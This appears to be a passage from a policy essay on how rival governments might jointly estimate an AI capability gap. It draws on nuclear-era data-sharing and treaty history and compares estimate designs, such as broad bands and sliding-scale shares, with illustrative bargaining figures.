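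Governments could start by auditing their own AI developers. Barnett recommends requiring developers to report their capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. Governments could also use outside auditors, interview employees or station inspectors permanently at the companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. A government needs this information to brief anyone else accurately. Rivals would then have to decide whether to accept each other's auditors or appoint one together. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, but he doubts that today's leaders would do the same for AI unless they thought it necessary to avoid a catastrophic race.

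### A shared centre that never opened

The United States and Russia once planned to share warning data around the clock. In January 1995, Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack. At the end of 1999, when both countries worried that the year 2000 date change would disrupt their computers, Russian and American officers watched for launches together at an air force base in Colorado. In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to create a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow.

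Each country would have supplied processed data from its warning systems, such as the time and place of a launch, the general class of missile and where it was heading. It would have withheld the raw readings, which could have shown how good its sensors were. The shared data would not have included a comparison of the two arsenals.

Even this limited exchange stalled when the two governments could not agree on whether Russia could tax the American equipment or who would be liable if something went wrong. As relations worsened, partly over missile defence, neither made enough effort to settle these points. Attempts to revive the plan in 2007 and 2009 failed, and the centre never opened.

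A joint team for AI estimates would face similar questions, such as whose computers it used and who would pay if a model leaked during testing. The Colorado exercise worked because it was temporary and had a narrow purpose and a fixed deadline. An equivalent for AI might be a single joint test of models that both countries have already released. It would reveal few secrets but show whether the two sides could agree on a figure. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise suggests that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

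### Making a joint estimate safer

A joint team could **report common dangers without ranking the states**. It might announce, for example, that leading models can now break into a widely used type of software. Both governments could then take precautions. If the danger was great enough, they might prefer a pause even if they knew who was ahead. But only two governments would contribute, so if the report described a danger that China's developers had never seen, Beijing would know that the Americans had found it. Adding contributors, such as allied governments and independent testers, would make the source harder to guess. The developer with the most valuable lead would have the strongest reason to stay out, and a government opposed to regulation might object to any official warning.

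If the governments wanted some idea of the ranking, the team could **publish broad bands instead of an exact gap**, such as "under six months" and "over six months". Small changes would not cause alarm every quarter, and a leader would not know exactly how strong its position was. But bands reveal most when the gap crosses a boundary, because everyone then knows it is about six months. Current estimates are also often off by two or three months, which could put a five-month gap in the wrong band. Bands do less than an exact figure to solve the problem of hidden strength, since a hopeful laggard might still gamble that its rival was at the weak end of the range. A leader near the strong end would want the exact figure published so that it could demand better terms.

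The governments could also **fix the terms before the team releases its estimate**. They would give the team their data and sign the agreement before seeing the result, so both would still have a reason to insure themselves. A government that already believed it was far ahead would refuse to sign, and its rival could infer from the refusal much of what the estimate would have shown. The leader might also want to break the agreement after seeing the result, so this design needs strong enforcement.

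A leading state would have less reason to break an agreement whose **terms adjust or expire as the gap changes**. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos explains that states often do not know how an agreement will divide the gains, so they sign for a limited period, see how it works and then renegotiate. Her main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. West Germany and Italy were among the states that resisted a permanent commitment, so the treaty initially ran for 25 years. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

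Koremenos also argues that the right to renegotiate is worth less when random events make it hard to tell how an agreement is working. The same applies when estimates of AI capabilities are uncertain. If the terms changed every quarter, the changes would often reflect measurement errors. It would be better to change the terms once a year, or only when the gap in capabilities had moved by more than the margin of error.

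An expiry date also gives a dissatisfied state a lawful way out. The Washington Naval Treaty ran until at least the end of 1936 and required members to give two years' notice before leaving, which Japan did in December 1934. The notice gave the other powers time to prepare, but in AI two years could be longer than the leader's entire lead. A laggard that expected to fall further behind would resist adjustable terms, and so would a leader that expected the laggard to catch up.

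### Three months, then eighteen

Suppose a joint team reports every quarter. Its first report puts the gap at three months, and its second puts it at eighteen.

The team would have to explain whether it was measuring the backward gap (how long ago the leader had a model as good as the laggard's best) or the forward gap (how long the laggard needs to match the leader's best model). The backward gap can't grow by more than three months in a quarter, because a laggard that made no progress would fall only three months further behind. A jump to eighteen months would therefore mean the first report was wrong, perhaps because the leader had hidden a model. The forward gap could jump without any error or concealment if the leader had just made a breakthrough. In this example, the leader has made such a breakthrough.

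The first report, which shows the two states nearly level, would help if each government had secretly thought itself well ahead, because both could then lower their demands. If the laggard had feared a gap of two years, it would now offer less, and the leader would lose concessions it might have won by saying nothing. If neither had known who was ahead, they could still share the future on roughly equal terms.

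The same report could make a race more dangerous, because either side might think it could win by going slightly faster. A pause would also be hard to police, because the side that was behind would be so close that it would need little time to catch up in secret. So the two governments would find it easier to agree on terms than to trust each other to keep them.

After the second report, a laggard that had hoped the leader was weak would offer more, which could make possible a deal that the leader's hidden strength had been blocking. But the leader would need less insurance and want a larger share. It would also have more room to take precautions. The laggard might give up the race, or gamble on unsafe systems if it feared defeat enough. It might even consider sabotage while it still had the means. A leader that took this threat seriously would have a reason to offer reassurance and better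 terms than its lead alone would justify.

The leader could now more easily catch a laggard that broke a pause, because the laggard would have much further to go. But the laggard would have less protection against the leader, since it might be unable to punish the leader for breaking the agreement.

Forethought's model can show how the design of the estimate affects the terms of a deal. Suppose a three-month lead gives the leader a 55 per cent chance of eventually controlling everything, an eight-month lead 80 per cent and an eighteen-month lead 95 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody can measure the chances.

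| Arrangement | Gap of three months | Gap of eighteen months |
|---|---|---|
| The team publishes the exact gap before the governments agree on terms | Leader accepts an even split | Leader wants at least 63 per cent |
| The team publishes only "under six months" or "over six months" before they agree on terms | Leader accepts an even split | Leader accepts an even split if it thinks eight months and eighteen are equally likely |
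| The governments sign an even split before the team publishes the gap | Leader keeps the deal | Leader would gain by breaking the deal |
| The governments first agree that the leader's share will start at 50 per cent and rise by one percentage point for each month beyond three | Leader gets 50 per cent and keeps the deal | Leader gets 65 per cent and keeps the deal |

The bands work in this example because the leader does not know how large its lead is. Leads of eight and eighteen months are equally likely, so its average chance of winning is 87.5 per cent. It values that chance at about 3,160 of the 10,000 units at stake, so half the units is a good offer. If its own tests had already shown that the lead was eighteen months, the public band would make no difference to it.

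The adjustable share is more robust, and the governments give up little to get it. Suppose they sign when each thinks it equally likely to end up eighteen months ahead or eighteen months behind. Each would then get either 6,500 or 3,500 units, a prospect it values as much as about 4,770 guaranteed units. An even split that was certain to last would give each 5,000, so each gives up about 230 units for a deal that the leader has no reason to break when it is eighteen months ahead.

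If the leader's chance of winning rose to 99 per cent, it would want more than 91 per cent of the total, so the sliding scale would have to be much steeper to keep it in the deal. Both sides would also have a reason to race, because each extra month of lead would be worth another 100 units. They could reduce this incentive by capping the leader's share, but the leader might then leave once its lead was large enough.

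A report on common dangers would not state the capability gap, so it would not change the bargaining over shares unless the governments could infer the gap from it. If the breakthrough behind the second report had also exposed a serious hazard, a warning about that hazard might persuade both sides to slow down, but it might equally reveal to the laggard that the leader had made a breakthrough.

### Leaks and slanted estimates

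All these designs assume that governments can control what information gets out and will believe it. Once an official leaks the exact figure behind a band, the band no longer conceals it. A partial leak can do more damage than a full one. If someone in the laggard's government released only the tests on which its models did well, its public might expect better terms than the leader would accept.

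National estimates can also be slanted towards a government's policy, much as the Air Force's forecasts of Soviet missiles suited its own interests. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that China was probably many years behind in building its own AI chips, and that American labs had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Both statements may be true, but a government could make its rival look weak by quoting only the first, or threatening by quoting only the second.

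The more a deal depends on an estimate, the more each side gains by slanting it. Under the sliding scale above, a leader that persuaded the team to add three months to the gap would receive another 300 units, and the laggard would gain as much by persuading the team to subtract three. Changes of this size are within the margin of error of current tests, so cheating would be hard to prove. If the team averaged two national figures, an agency that moved its own figure by two months would shift the result by one.

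The team could protect itself by choosing its tests before seeing any results, publishing all the scores and recording disagreements, as American intelligence recorded the Air Force's dissent in 1961. The two governments could also approve the text line by line, as governments do with the summaries of UN climate reports. That would make it awkward for either to reject the findings later, but each could veto any number it disliked.

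Both governments would keep making their own secret estimates. If the leading state publicly accepted that it was three months ahead but its own agencies put the gap at twelve, it would probably bargain as if it were twelve months ahead, and the lagging state would not understand why the leader was asking for so much.
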